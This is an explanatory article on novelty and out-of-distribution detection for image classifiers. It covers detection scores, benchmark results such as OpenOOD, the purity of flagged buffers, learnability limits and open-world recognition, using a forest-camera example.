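# Novelty and out-of-distribution detection as a trigger for learning

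## What it means for an unfamiliar input to trigger learning

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether an input belongs to a kind absent from a machine-learning system's training data. It is needed because engineers usually build a classifier by fixing a list of classes, training on examples of them, and assuming that every later input will come from the same distribution as the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a standard survey of the field, calls this the closed-world assumption. A food classifier built on this assumption has no output for "not food", so it assigns a user's selfie to one of its dishes, sometimes with high confidence.

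Several research communities study how to detect unfamiliar inputs, under different names. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means detecting whether an input comes from outside the distribution of the training data. Open-set recognition also requires the system to classify the known classes correctly. Researchers in anomaly detection tend to regard an unfamiliar input as a defect or a fraud, whereas those in novelty detection, as Yang and colleagues describe it, regard it as a resource for later learning.

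A system that treats unfamiliar inputs as something to learn from does open-world learning. In *Open-world Machine Learning*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) divide this into rejecting unknown inputs, discovering new classes among the rejected inputs, and adding those classes to the classifier. Learning is only one possible response to an input flagged as unfamiliar. A system can also pass the input to a person or decline to answer, and it can combine these responses. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car encounters a deer, which was not among its training classes. The car first slows down or stops, then learns about deer afterwards.

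### One species through the loop

A hypothetical classifier sorts photographs from a forest camera into four species: fox, badger, wild boar and red deer. One night a raccoon dog, which is not one of the four, walks past the camera.

The first step is to score how novel each photograph is. The network computes one number per species, z₁ to z₄, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. The probability of species c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of all four exponentials. A simple novelty score, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the field's baseline, is 1 minus the largest probability. A clear fox might produce the numbers 7, 2, 1 and 0, which give "fox" a probability of 0.99 and the photograph a novelty score of 0.01. The raccoon dog might produce 2.0, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.1. "Fox" is still the most probable species, but its probability is only 0.49, so the novelty score is 0.51.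 Other scores measure how far the photograph lies from the training examples in the network's internal features.

The engineers have to choose a threshold for the score before any raccoon dog turns up. They commonly use the network to score photographs of the known species that they kept out of training, then pick the value that 95% of them stay below. Suppose that value is 0.30. The raccoon dog's score exceeds it, so the system flags the photograph. The system also flags about 5% of ordinary fox and badger photographs, because the threshold was set to leave that share above it.

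One photograph is usually too little to define a new class, so the system stores it in a buffer until more like it arrive. The stored images then need labels. A person can look through the buffer and type "raccoon dog", or a clustering algorithm can group the images by their features and treat a tight group as a new, unnamed class.

The engineers now give the network a fifth output and train it on the raccoon dogs. This is class-incremental learning, which means adding new classes to one classifier over time, mostly without the old training data. This is difficult because all five species share the same internal weights. If the new batch contains only raccoon dogs, training can reduce the error by pushing every answer towards "raccoon dog", with no penalty for misclassifying badgers. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. Mixing some stored photographs of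 the old species into the batch is one way to limit it.

The last step is to reset the threshold. The update changed the model's weights, which changed the score of every photograph, including those of old species, so a cut-off of 0.30 no longer guarantees a 5% rate of false triggers. The held-out photographs must also now include raccoon dogs, which have become familiar. The three-step cycle of Zhu and colleagues has no separate step for resetting the threshold, though the next round of detection depends on it.

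### Vigilance and growth in early networks

The idea of making learning depend on a failed match is about forty years old. In *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, Carpenter and Grossberg (1986) started from what they called the stability-plasticity dilemma: a recognition system must learn significant new events without letting irrelevant or often repeated ones erode what it has already learned. One subsystem of their network holds the learned categories, and another, the orienting subsystem, interrupts when an input fits none of them.

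Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019), in *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, set out the procedure as an algorithm. The network finds the category that responds most strongly to the input and compares the input with that category's stored template. In the original version, ART 1, inputs are lists of features that are either present or absent, and the match is

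M = (features present in both input and template) / (features present in the input).

The network then compares M with a fixed number between 0 and 1, called the vigilance. If an input has ten features and the best template contains eight of them, M is 0.8. With vigilance at 0.7, the network assigns the input to that category and trims the template to the eight shared features. With vigilance at 0.9, it rejects that category and tries the next best. The network creates a new category, with the input as its template, only when the match falls below vigilance for every existing category. A strange input therefore cannot overwrite an old category, because only a category that already matches well can change.

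Vigilance is a novelty threshold and, like any such threshold, is hard to choose. Higher values produce more categories, each narrower. Brito da Silva and colleagues observe that users of the method must choose the vigilance instead of the number of clusters. Carpenter and Grossberg proposed a way to adjust vigilance during use. When a wrong recognition leads to negative reinforcement, vigilance rises and the network learns finer distinctions. This corrects the error of grouping different things together, but they gave no corresponding method for a network that has split one thing into two.

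Roboticists used a similar design. In *A Real–Time Novelty Detector For A Mobile Robot*, Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro (2000) had a robot build a model of "normality" from sonar scans as it explored, and scored each new scan against that model. Two years later the same researchers published the grow-when-required network, which adds a unit when the best-matching unit responds only weakly to an input and has already had enough training. The training requirement matters because a weak response from a barely trained unit may mean only that the unit needs more training.

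Neither design has a buffer or a person who checks labels. A single input is enough to create a new category, so an input wrongly flagged as novel immediately changes what the network has learned.

### Four outcomes

An input is either novel or familiar, and the detector either flags it or lets it pass. Each of these four cases affects later training differently.

| Input | Detector | Outcome | Effect on later training |
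|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon dog | flags it | correct detection | The photograph joins the buffer and helps to define the new class. |
| Fox | flags it | false trigger | A person spends time on a known animal, or a clustering algorithm mixes foxes into the new class or founds a second "fox" class. |
| Raccoon dog | lets it pass | missed novelty | The photograph gets the name of a known species. If the system retrains on its own answers, "fox" absorbs raccoon dogs. |
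| Fox | lets it pass | correct pass | The classifier answers as usual and nothing triggers learning. |

False triggers are easier to find than missed novelties because they sit in the buffer, where somebody may look at them. Nobody reviews the photographs that the detector let pass, so a missed novelty can go unnoticed for as long as the system runs. It can also cause problems later. Zhu and colleagues argue that when a network maps unknown classes onto the region of known ones, trying to learn those classes later causes catastrophic forgetting. In the example, the network has to move raccoon dogs out of a region it already uses for foxes, and it may get worse at recognizing foxes.

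Misses also bias the sample. The raccoon dogs that reach the buffer are the ones that looked least like foxes, so the new class starts without the borderline animals that would teach the classifier most about where the two species divide.

### New things and new conditions

Even a correct flag only establishes that an input differs from the training data. Whether it holds anything worth learning depends on how it differs. Write X for inputs and Y for labels, and P for their probabilities. Under covariate shift the inputs change while the right label for any given input stays the same. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) gives the formal version:

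P_test(X) ≠ P_train(X), with P_test(Y | X) = P_train(Y | X).

A fox in fog and images from a new camera are examples of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the labels do not. Under semantic shift, the distribution of labels changes, P_test(Y) ≠ P_train(Y). This definition would include a spring in which foxes only become more common, so *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several classifiers into one detector, adds that the change must introduce classes absent from training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a broader definition that also includes changed label frequencies and redefined labels.

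Most work on OOD detection aims to detect new classes. *COOkeD* treats a covariate-shifted input as familiar because the classifier should still label it correctly. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new classes and covariate shift as independent axes and gives each its own detector. One detector should flag a bicycle as an unknown category, while the other should warn that a system is now running at night, when the categories may be familiar but accuracy will probably drop.

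The forest camera's buffer may contain a raccoon dog, a fox in fog, and a frame blurred past recognition by rain on the lens, all with the same novelty score. The raccoon dog needs a new label. The foggy fox is a useful extra example of "fox", but would do harm if it were used to start a new class. The classifier can learn nothing about animals from the blurred frame. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues against yes-or-no detection for this reason, since in a system that keeps learning, one shift may call for cleaning up the input, another for discarding it, and another for retraining. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) states that its method measures similarity between distributions and does not sort samples by their suitability for further learning.

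A learner that trusts the raw score will also tend to collect too many foggy images and too few close relatives of the animals on its list. Benchmark builders distinguish "near" novelty, where the new classes resemble the old, from "far" novelty. According to *COOkeD*, far test sets combine new classes with a marked covariate shift, which makes them easier to tell apart from the training data, while near sets differ only in class. A raccoon dog in the usual forest light is therefore hard to detect as novel. Zhu and colleagues warn that, conversely, a detector can mistake familiar classes from another domain for novel ones.

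### AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95%

Researchers test a detector on a mix of familiar and novel inputs, and they mainly report two figures. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of novel inputs the detector flags against the share of familiar inputs it flags, as the threshold varies across its full range. The area equals the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and one that guesses scores 50%.

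The other figure is the false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR at 95%. *In or Out?* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and then measures the share of novel inputs it also accepts. "Positive" here means familiar, as it does in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats novel inputs as the positive class instead, so the same name refers to a different quantity. If familiar inputs are the positive class, a value of 20% means that the detector accepts 20% of novel inputs while 5% of familiar inputs cause false triggers. If novel inputs are the positive class, it means that 20% of familiar inputs cause false triggers while the detector misses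 5% of novel inputs.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in the literature, along with papers that state neither. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), an otherwise careful survey, defines the figure as the proportion of novel inputs taken for familiar, but then inconsistently describes it as a measure of false alarms. The choice of convention doesn't affect AUROC, because swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves it unchanged.

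Neither figure determines how a detector will behave in use, where a single threshold must be set without knowing what inputs will arrive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested this with ODIN on a network for CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They set the rate of false triggers at 5% and counted misses on three sets of novel images. ODIN missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet (everyday objects), 11.4% from LSUN (scenes) and 50.9% from SVHN (photographed house numbers). A second detector, SNGP, did worst on Tiny ImageNet, where it missed 14.1%, and missed only about 5% of each of the other two sets. A detector's miss rate therefore depends heavily on which novel images the testers chose.

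They also object that AUROC measures how much the scores of familiar and novel inputs overlap but ignores how far apart they are. Two detectors can have the same AUROC even if one works across a wide range of thresholds and the other works only at a precisely set one. The second detector is a poor choice for a system that keeps learning, because each update shifts the scores.

### The purity of the flagged set

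AUROC also does not measure the share of flagged inputs that are in fact novel, which may matter most for learning. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* lists AUROC's insensitivity to class imbalance as an advantage, and uses equal numbers of familiar and novel inputs in its tests. Outside the laboratory, novel inputs are often rare, so the buffer can fill mostly with familiar inputs that were flagged by mistake.

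The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule. Let π be the novel share of all inputs, t the detection rate (the share of novel inputs that the detector flags) and f the false-trigger rate (the share of familiar inputs that it flags). Out of N inputs, πN are novel and the detector flags πtN of them. The other (1 − π)N are familiar, and it flags (1 − π)fN of those. Dividing the novel flags by all flags gives

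purity = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Suppose the forest camera takes 10,000 photographs and the detector has t = 60% and f = 5%. If 1% of the photographs show new species, the detector flags 60 of those 100 and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. The buffer then holds 555 photographs, of which 10.8% are novel. If new species make up 10% of the photographs, the same detector flags 600 novel and 450 familiar ones, and purity is 57.1%.

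When novelty is rare, improving the detection rate barely raises the buffer's purity. At π = 1%, a detector that caught every new animal but still had a 5% false-trigger rate would reach a purity of only 17%. With detection still at 60%, cutting false triggers from 5% to 1% would raise purity to 38%, and a buffer that is half novel would require a false-trigger rate of about 0.6%. Raising the threshold lowers both f and t, so the buffer becomes purer but the detector misses more new species.

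The loop also changes π as it runs. Once the classifier has learned the raccoon dog, photographs of raccoon dogs count as familiar, so the novel share falls. If that species accounted for most of the novelty, π might drop from 10% to 1%. Even if the detector's error rates stayed the same, the buffer would go from mostly new animals to nearly nine false triggers in every ten photographs.

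## How often detectors err: the OpenOOD benchmark

OpenOOD is a public benchmark that measures how well novelty detectors for image classifiers separate familiar inputs from novel ones. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe the current edition, which covers 40 methods. They wanted a common test because the more than 100 papers they surveyed did not choose test images consistently. Some researchers had also tuned their detectors on the same novel images they later used for testing. Gitpedia's *OpenOOD*, a third-party copy of the project's page, listed v1.5 as the latest release in mid-2026 and version 2.0 as planned.

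OpenOOD's largest test uses ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and has 45,000 familiar test images. Its two near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist (plants), Textures (surface patterns) and OpenImage-O (a broad mix). A smaller version uses the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Its near sets show other everyday objects, and its far sets show digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

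For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets into "near" and "far" by content. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so they called a set "near" if detectors did badly on it. Low near-OOD scores on ImageNet are therefore partly a result of how the sets were labeled, though the size of the gap between near and far scores is still informative.

### Four novelty scores

Four of the best-known scores work on a trained classifier without retraining it. Two use the network's outputs, z₁ to z_K for K classes, and two use its features h(x), the list of values that the last internal layer computes for an image x.

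The maximum softmax probability is the baseline from the forest-camera example. As a novelty score it is

1 − max_c [ exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j) ].

The raccoon dog, with outputs 2.0, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.1, scored 0.51. This score depends only on the differences between the outputs. Suppose a photograph shows a fox next to a badger and produces 7.0, 6.6, 5.4 and 5.1. Each output is 5 higher than the raccoon dog's, so the score is again 0.51, although both animals are familiar.

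The energy score keeps the overall level of the outputs:

E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(z_c).

Energy is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated outputs. Higher energy indicates a more novel input. The clear fox, with outputs 7, 2, 1 and 0, has an energy of −7.0. The raccoon dog has −2.7, and the fox with the badger has −7.7, so a threshold at −5 would flag only the raccoon dog. Energy fails when a novel animal produces a large output for a known species.

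The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class, in units of the normal spread of the data. First, one computes the features of all training images, the mean μ_c of each class, and a covariance matrix S, which records how much the features vary around their class means and how they vary together. The score of a new image is then

D(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

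Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. An image 2 units from the fox mean along the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1, while an image 2 units away along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16, because foxes vary much less in that direction.

The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. One scales every feature list to length 1, stores the lists for the training images, and measures the distance from the new image to each of them. The score is the distance to the k-th closest:

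s_k(x) = ‖u(x) − u₍k₎‖, where u(x) = h(x) / ‖h(x)‖.

With k = 1, a single odd training photograph could make a novel animal look familiar, so users normally choose a larger k. The method must keep the training features in memory, and Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods that can slow inference by orders of magnitude.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD results

Zhang and colleagues tested these scores with ResNet classifiers, a common type of image network. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the sets in each group.

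| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

An AUROC of 76% means that, given one novel and one familiar image, the detector rates the novel one as more familiar about a quarter of the time. On ImageNet's near sets, the newer scores in the table do not improve on softmax, the simplest score, and the Mahalanobis distance does little better than guessing. ASH, the best method that works on a standard classifier, removes most of the values in a late layer and simplifies the rest. It reached 78.2% on the near sets and 95.7% on the far sets. Training the classifier on more heavily altered images raised ASH's score on the near sets to 82.2%,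 the highest in the study.

The rankings also change with the classifier. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which used a transformer network called Swin-T, ASH scored 45.9% on SSB-hard and 47.1% on NINCO, both worse than guessing. Softmax scored 71.8% and 81.7% on the same sets. An engineer therefore cannot safely choose a detector by its leaderboard rank without testing it on the network it will be used with. Scores again vary with the novel images too. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports scores for ODIN from 82.2% to 95.3% across the CIFAR-10 sets.

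### The full-spectrum test

OpenOOD's full-spectrum test adds images of familiar things under changed conditions, which the standard test leaves out, and counts them as familiar. For ImageNet, these are images with artificial corruptions such as blur, images in other styles such as drawings, and a new sample of photographs collected in a slightly different way. The novel images stay the same. A detector therefore scores lower if it ranks a blurred photo of a dog as more novel than a photo of an unknown animal.

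Most methods lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC. Softmax's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near sets and from 85.2% to 72.3% on the far sets. The best near-OOD result was 69.7%, from the SHE method combined with altered training images. In more recent tests, *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that ASH performed best among the compared methods that reshape a network's internal values.

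Researchers disagree about whether a detector should lose points for flagging a blurred image of a dog. Zhang and colleagues argue that it should, because a person would still call it a dog and the flag would stop the classifier from giving an answer that might have been right. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that such images should be flagged because the network's answers on them may be unreliable. The benchmark's figures give this objection some support, since the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% on ordinary familiar images to 54.4% once the changed ones were included. Flagging a blurred dog is often reasonable if the flag only sends the image to a person. But when a flag starts a new class, every blurred dog in the buffer is a false trigger, so the full-spectrum score is the relevant one.

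### Newer networks and a harder test

Scores have risen a good deal since 2023, mainly because the underlying networks have improved. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large pretrained image network, using the novel sets from OpenOOD and some others. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the best detector for each set missed 33.1% of the novel images in SSB-hard, 16.9% in NINCO, 21.2% in Textures, 5.8% in OpenImage-O and 1.2% in the iNaturalist plant set. AUROC was 92.7% on SSB-hard and 96.7% on NINCO.

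These figures are optimistic for two reasons. First, the researchers picked the best detector separately for each set, which nobody can do before the novel inputs arrive. Second, the network had also trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that SSB-hard's categories come from, so it has probably seen many of those classes even though they aren't in the classifier's final list.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a harder test. They took 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had left without a class, and asked trained annotators to identify them using image search and AI descriptions. The annotators found that 655 showed things outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Another 962 showed a known class, and the annotators could not decide on the remaining 980.

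On the 655 images, the best detector with EVA02-L missed 65.0%. No combination of network and detector missed fewer than 51%. The images are unusually hard because each had already passed for a known class when ImageNet was put together. They also come from the same collection as the familiar images, so a detector can't use differences in how the images were collected, as it can when novel images come from somewhere else. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces one inflated detection gain to this kind of cue.

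Faulty test sets can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a near-OOD benchmark whose "novel" images included a class from the training data. Correcting the error raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

### Why density models fail

Density models can fail badly at detecting unfamiliar images, though they seem like a more direct solution. A density model learns a probability density p(x) over whole images, so a detector could flag any image with a low density, or likelihood. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that three kinds of density model trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to the training photographs. A detector that flags low likelihood would therefore treat the house numbers as more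 familiar than the training data.

One explanation is that the data lie away from the points of highest density. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a model treats each as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-density of an image is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared values, so the image with the highest density is all zeros, a flat grey square. In a typical draw, the squares add up to about 3,072, which puts its log-density about 1,536 below that of the grey square. Yet the model would practically never generate anything close to the grey square.

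Statisticians call the region where a distribution's samples fall the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed checking whether an input's likelihood is in the normal range for the model, so that an unusually high likelihood also counts as a warning. This caught the novel images in several cases where likelihood alone had failed. It cannot detect novel images whose likelihoods are in the normal range.

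*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) offers another explanation, noting that the failure is most likely when the foreign images are simpler than the training images, such as digits on a plain background compared with a horse in a field. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) advises against using several convolutional density models for this task until researchers solve the problem, and suggests comparing any such model with a plain multivariate normal distribution.

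Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that even a perfect density model of the familiar data would not be enough to detect novelty. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is novel depend on the ratio p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar), and such a model supplies only the denominator. In their example, which uses single numbers instead of images, familiar numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel ones have mean 2 and the same variance. A perfect model of the familiar data flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, whose mean lies far to the left of all the data, ranks larger numbers as more novel and has an AUROC of 92.1%. It does better because the novel numbers happen to lie mostly to the right, which cannot be learned from the familiar data alone.

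### Can a system learn to detect novelty?

The same lack of information underlies a mathematical argument that no algorithm can solve the problem in general. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend results first published in 2022. They use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets as close as one likes to the best available rule. The algorithm must do this for every data distribution the problem allows. They derive a condition that any learnable case must satisfy, then use it to prove that OOD detection is not learnable in several scenarios.

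A simple case shows how learnability can fail. Let π be the novel share of inputs, R_in the error rate on familiar inputs and R_out the error rate on novel ones. The overall error is

R = (1 − π) R_in + π R_out.

Suppose that 10% of fox photographs and 10% of raccoon dog photographs show only a dark shape, and that the two species' shapes look the same. A detector that passes every dark shape has R_in = 0 and R_out = 10%. One that flags them all has R_in = 10% and R_out = 0. The first is better if π is below one half, and the second is better if π is above it. Training photographs of known species contain no information about π, so no number of them is enough to determine which detector is better.

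Even if familiar and novel inputs never overlap, their variety makes them hard to tell apart. A finite set of fox photographs can't show every pose and angle. If novel inputs could be anything, a learner can't tell whether an image with a new pose or angle shows a fox or an unknown animal. Some restriction on what novel inputs can look like has to come from outside the training data.

Fang and colleagues point out that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. A forest camera, for instance, will photograph only a limited range of animals. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability. In PAC theory, uniform learnability requires one amount of training data to be enough for every allowed distribution, while non-uniform learnability lets harder distributions require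 more. Under the non-uniform definition, several of the negative results become positive, and the paper gives algorithms for the learnable cases. These results have limited practical use because an engineer does not know which distribution the camera's images will come from, and so cannot tell how much data is enough.

### The "wrong questions" critique

Li and colleagues raise a related objection, that detectors built on classifiers do not measure whether an image comes from a different distribution. A classifier learns features that separate its known classes, and its training does not require it to learn any others. Feature-based scores such as the Mahalanobis distance therefore measure whether an image's features are unusual, and output-based scores such as softmax measure whether the choice among known labels is uncertain.

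In one experiment on how features can fail, a network was trained to recognize only airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on dogs. Its training had never required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and it gave both nearly the same features. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the features lack the information needed to tell dogs from cats.

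Output-based scores can mistake familiar images for novel ones and novel images for familiar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate even though the image is familiar. In tests by Li and colleagues, the scores separated such photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. The network was as confident about the novel "striped" images in Textures as about familiar photographs, and the scores distinguished the two no better than chance.

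The strongest reply to this critique is that a large pretrained network, having seen a great variety of images, may well have learned the difference between cats and dogs even if its final classifier doesn't need it. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, outperformed a supervised network of the same size in all their detection tests. Li and colleagues accept that scale helps, but say it does so slowly. To estimate the best result a network's features allow, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, which no real detector could do. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, the classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult near-OOD set. This is only an estimate of the ceiling, since a nonlinear classifier might do better. Real detectors scored lower still, largely because they have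 no way to identify in advance which features will matter for the novel images.

Another approach uses vision-language models, which match images with text. A user can give the model names of things outside the known classes, and an image's novelty score rises as it matches those names better than the known ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a version of this approach and reports an AUROC of 95.1% on CIFAR-10's near sets and 99.3% on its far sets, but 84.2% on NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested one such model on their 655 hard images. It missed 51.3% of them when given the names of about 19,600 near relatives of the known classes, suggested by a language model, but only 6.0% when given the correct names of the novel objects. The model's features were good enough to detect most of these objects, but only when their names were supplied in advance.

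Another reply is to train on outliers, that is, on examples of things outside the known classes. The usual method, outlier exposure, adds a term to the training objective:

L = (average classification loss on familiar images) + α × (average loss on outliers, with every class equally likely as the target).

The second term trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on outliers, and α sets its weight. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this raised near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.0% to 94.8%. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, AUROC rose 1.5 points on the near sets and fell 1.1 on the far ones. They conclude that training on outliers helps mainly when the novel inputs that come later resemble those outliers. Li and colleagues found that a network trained this way was over 10% less accurate on familiar things under changed conditions.

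Giving the classifier an explicit "other" class has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognized bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A third approach measures the network's uncertainty about its own parameters, for example by comparing several separately trained copies. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, while the number of unknown things in the world stays the same.

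The critique shows that a classifier's features may not reveal novelty. Detectors can still be useful, as the 1.2% miss rate on iNaturalist plants shows. They are unreliable mostly on inputs closely related to the known classes.

### What a score means for a trigger

Rozumnyi and colleagues' NINCO result is one of the better near-OOD figures so far. The detector accepts 95% of familiar images and misses 16.9% of novel ones. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel, as in the earlier forest-camera calculation, it flags 83 of them and again produces 495 false triggers, so only 14% of the buffer is novel.

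At the 65.0% miss rate on the 655 hard images, the detector would make only 35 discoveries for the same 495 false triggers. The figure of 495 assumes that familiar inputs look like the held-out images used to set the threshold. The full-spectrum results suggest that a week of fog would cause more false triggers.

Zhang and colleagues use the opposite convention, with novel images as the positive class. Under their convention, a false-positive rate of 16.9% would mean that the detector catches 95 of the 100 novel inputs and produces 1,673 false triggers. An engineer who finds 495 false triggers too many could raise the threshold until only 1% of familiar inputs exceed it, which would reduce the number to 99. The published score does not show how many novel inputs the detector would still catch at that threshold.

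## How detection errors enter new classes: open-world recognition

A classifier that trains on the images it flags as unknown also trains on its detector's mistakes. Computer vision researchers call the process of rejecting unknown objects and then adding their classes "open-world recognition", and their early tests of it left out these mistakes.

### The definition and open space risk

Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, defined open-world recognition by three components. The first is a recognition function, which assigns each image either to a known class or to the label 0 (unknown). It consists of one scoring function per class and a novelty detector, which determines from all the scores together whether the image belongs to any known class. The second is a labelling process, which names the images marked unknown. The third is an incremental learner, which adds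 a scoring function for each newly named class without retraining the whole system. Bendale and Boult hoped to automate every step eventually, but in their work they assumed people would supply the labels.

They also required every scoring function to limit its open space risk. Open space is the part of feature space that lies far from all the training examples. To define it, one takes a ball S_o large enough to hold the training examples and the space around them, then removes a small ball of radius r around each example. What remains is the open space O. For a class y with scoring function f_y, the risk is

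R_O(f_y) = ∫_O f_y(x) dx / ∫_{S_o} f_y(x) dx.

If f_y is 1 where the classifier answers "fox" and 0 elsewhere, this is the share of the "fox" region that lies in open space. Suppose each photograph has a single feature between 0 and 100. The fox examples and their small margins cover 20 to 30, and all the badgers lie above 60. A classifier that answers "fox" for everything below 50 has a "fox" region of 50 units, 40 of them in open space, so its risk is 0.8. One that answers "fox" only between 18 and 32 has a region of 14 units, 4 of them in open space, so its risk is 0.29. Both separate foxes from badgers perfectly, but only the first would label an unknown animal at 5 "fox".

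Bendale and Boult add open space risk to the ordinary training error and minimize the sum. Minimizing the risk alone would be useless, because a classifier that recognizes only its training photographs has no open space risk. They proved that if a score falls steadily with distance from the training examples, setting a suitable threshold on the score can reduce the risk to any chosen level.

Softmax probabilities don't have this property because they depend only on the differences between class scores. For example, a classifier might weight each class by exp(−d/2), where d is the image's distance from the class average. An image at distance 0 from the fox average and 10 from the badger average then gets a fox probability of 0.993. An image at distances 100 and 110 gets the same probability, although it resembles neither animal.

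### Nearest Non-Outlier and the Extreme Value Machine

Bendale and Boult's own algorithm, Nearest Non-Outlier, stores the mean feature vector μ_i of each class. A matrix W, learned once at the start, projects the features into a smaller space in which distances separate the classes better. The score for class i is

f_i(x) = C (1 − ‖Wᵀx − Wᵀμ_i‖ / τ),

where C is a constant and τ is the distance at which the score reaches zero. The algorithm rules out every class whose mean is τ or more away, and marks the image as unknown if no class is left. With τ = 10, a raccoon dog at distances 11, 12, 15 and 16 from the four known species is unknown. A raccoon dog at distance 8 from the fox mean is a missed novelty.

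Once people have labelled a batch of raccoon dog images, the algorithm computes their mean and adds it to the list of class means. This takes almost no time and doesn't change the old means. But it can cause errors in old classes, because a fox image nearer to the raccoon dog mean than to the fox mean is now misclassified.

For the tests, Bendale and Boult used the 2010 edition of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and divided its test set into 500 known and 500 unknown classes. They learned W and τ on 50 or 200 of the known classes, then added further classes in steps. At each step they tested the system on the classes it had learned so far together with 100, 200 or 500 unknown ones. The open-world error is the sum of two rates:

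ε_OW = (share of known images given a wrong answer) + (share of unknown images not marked unknown).

In the largest test, with 500 classes learned and 500 unknown, Nearest Non-Outlier improved on a plain nearest-mean classifier by almost 74%, but much of that gain comes from having a reject option. The plain classifier cannot label an image "unknown", so it gets every unknown image wrong. A nearest-mean classifier that rejects images with a low softmax probability is a more informative baseline. In a smaller test, it did about as badly as the plain version and much worse than Nearest Non-Outlier, as expected from the argument about distances.

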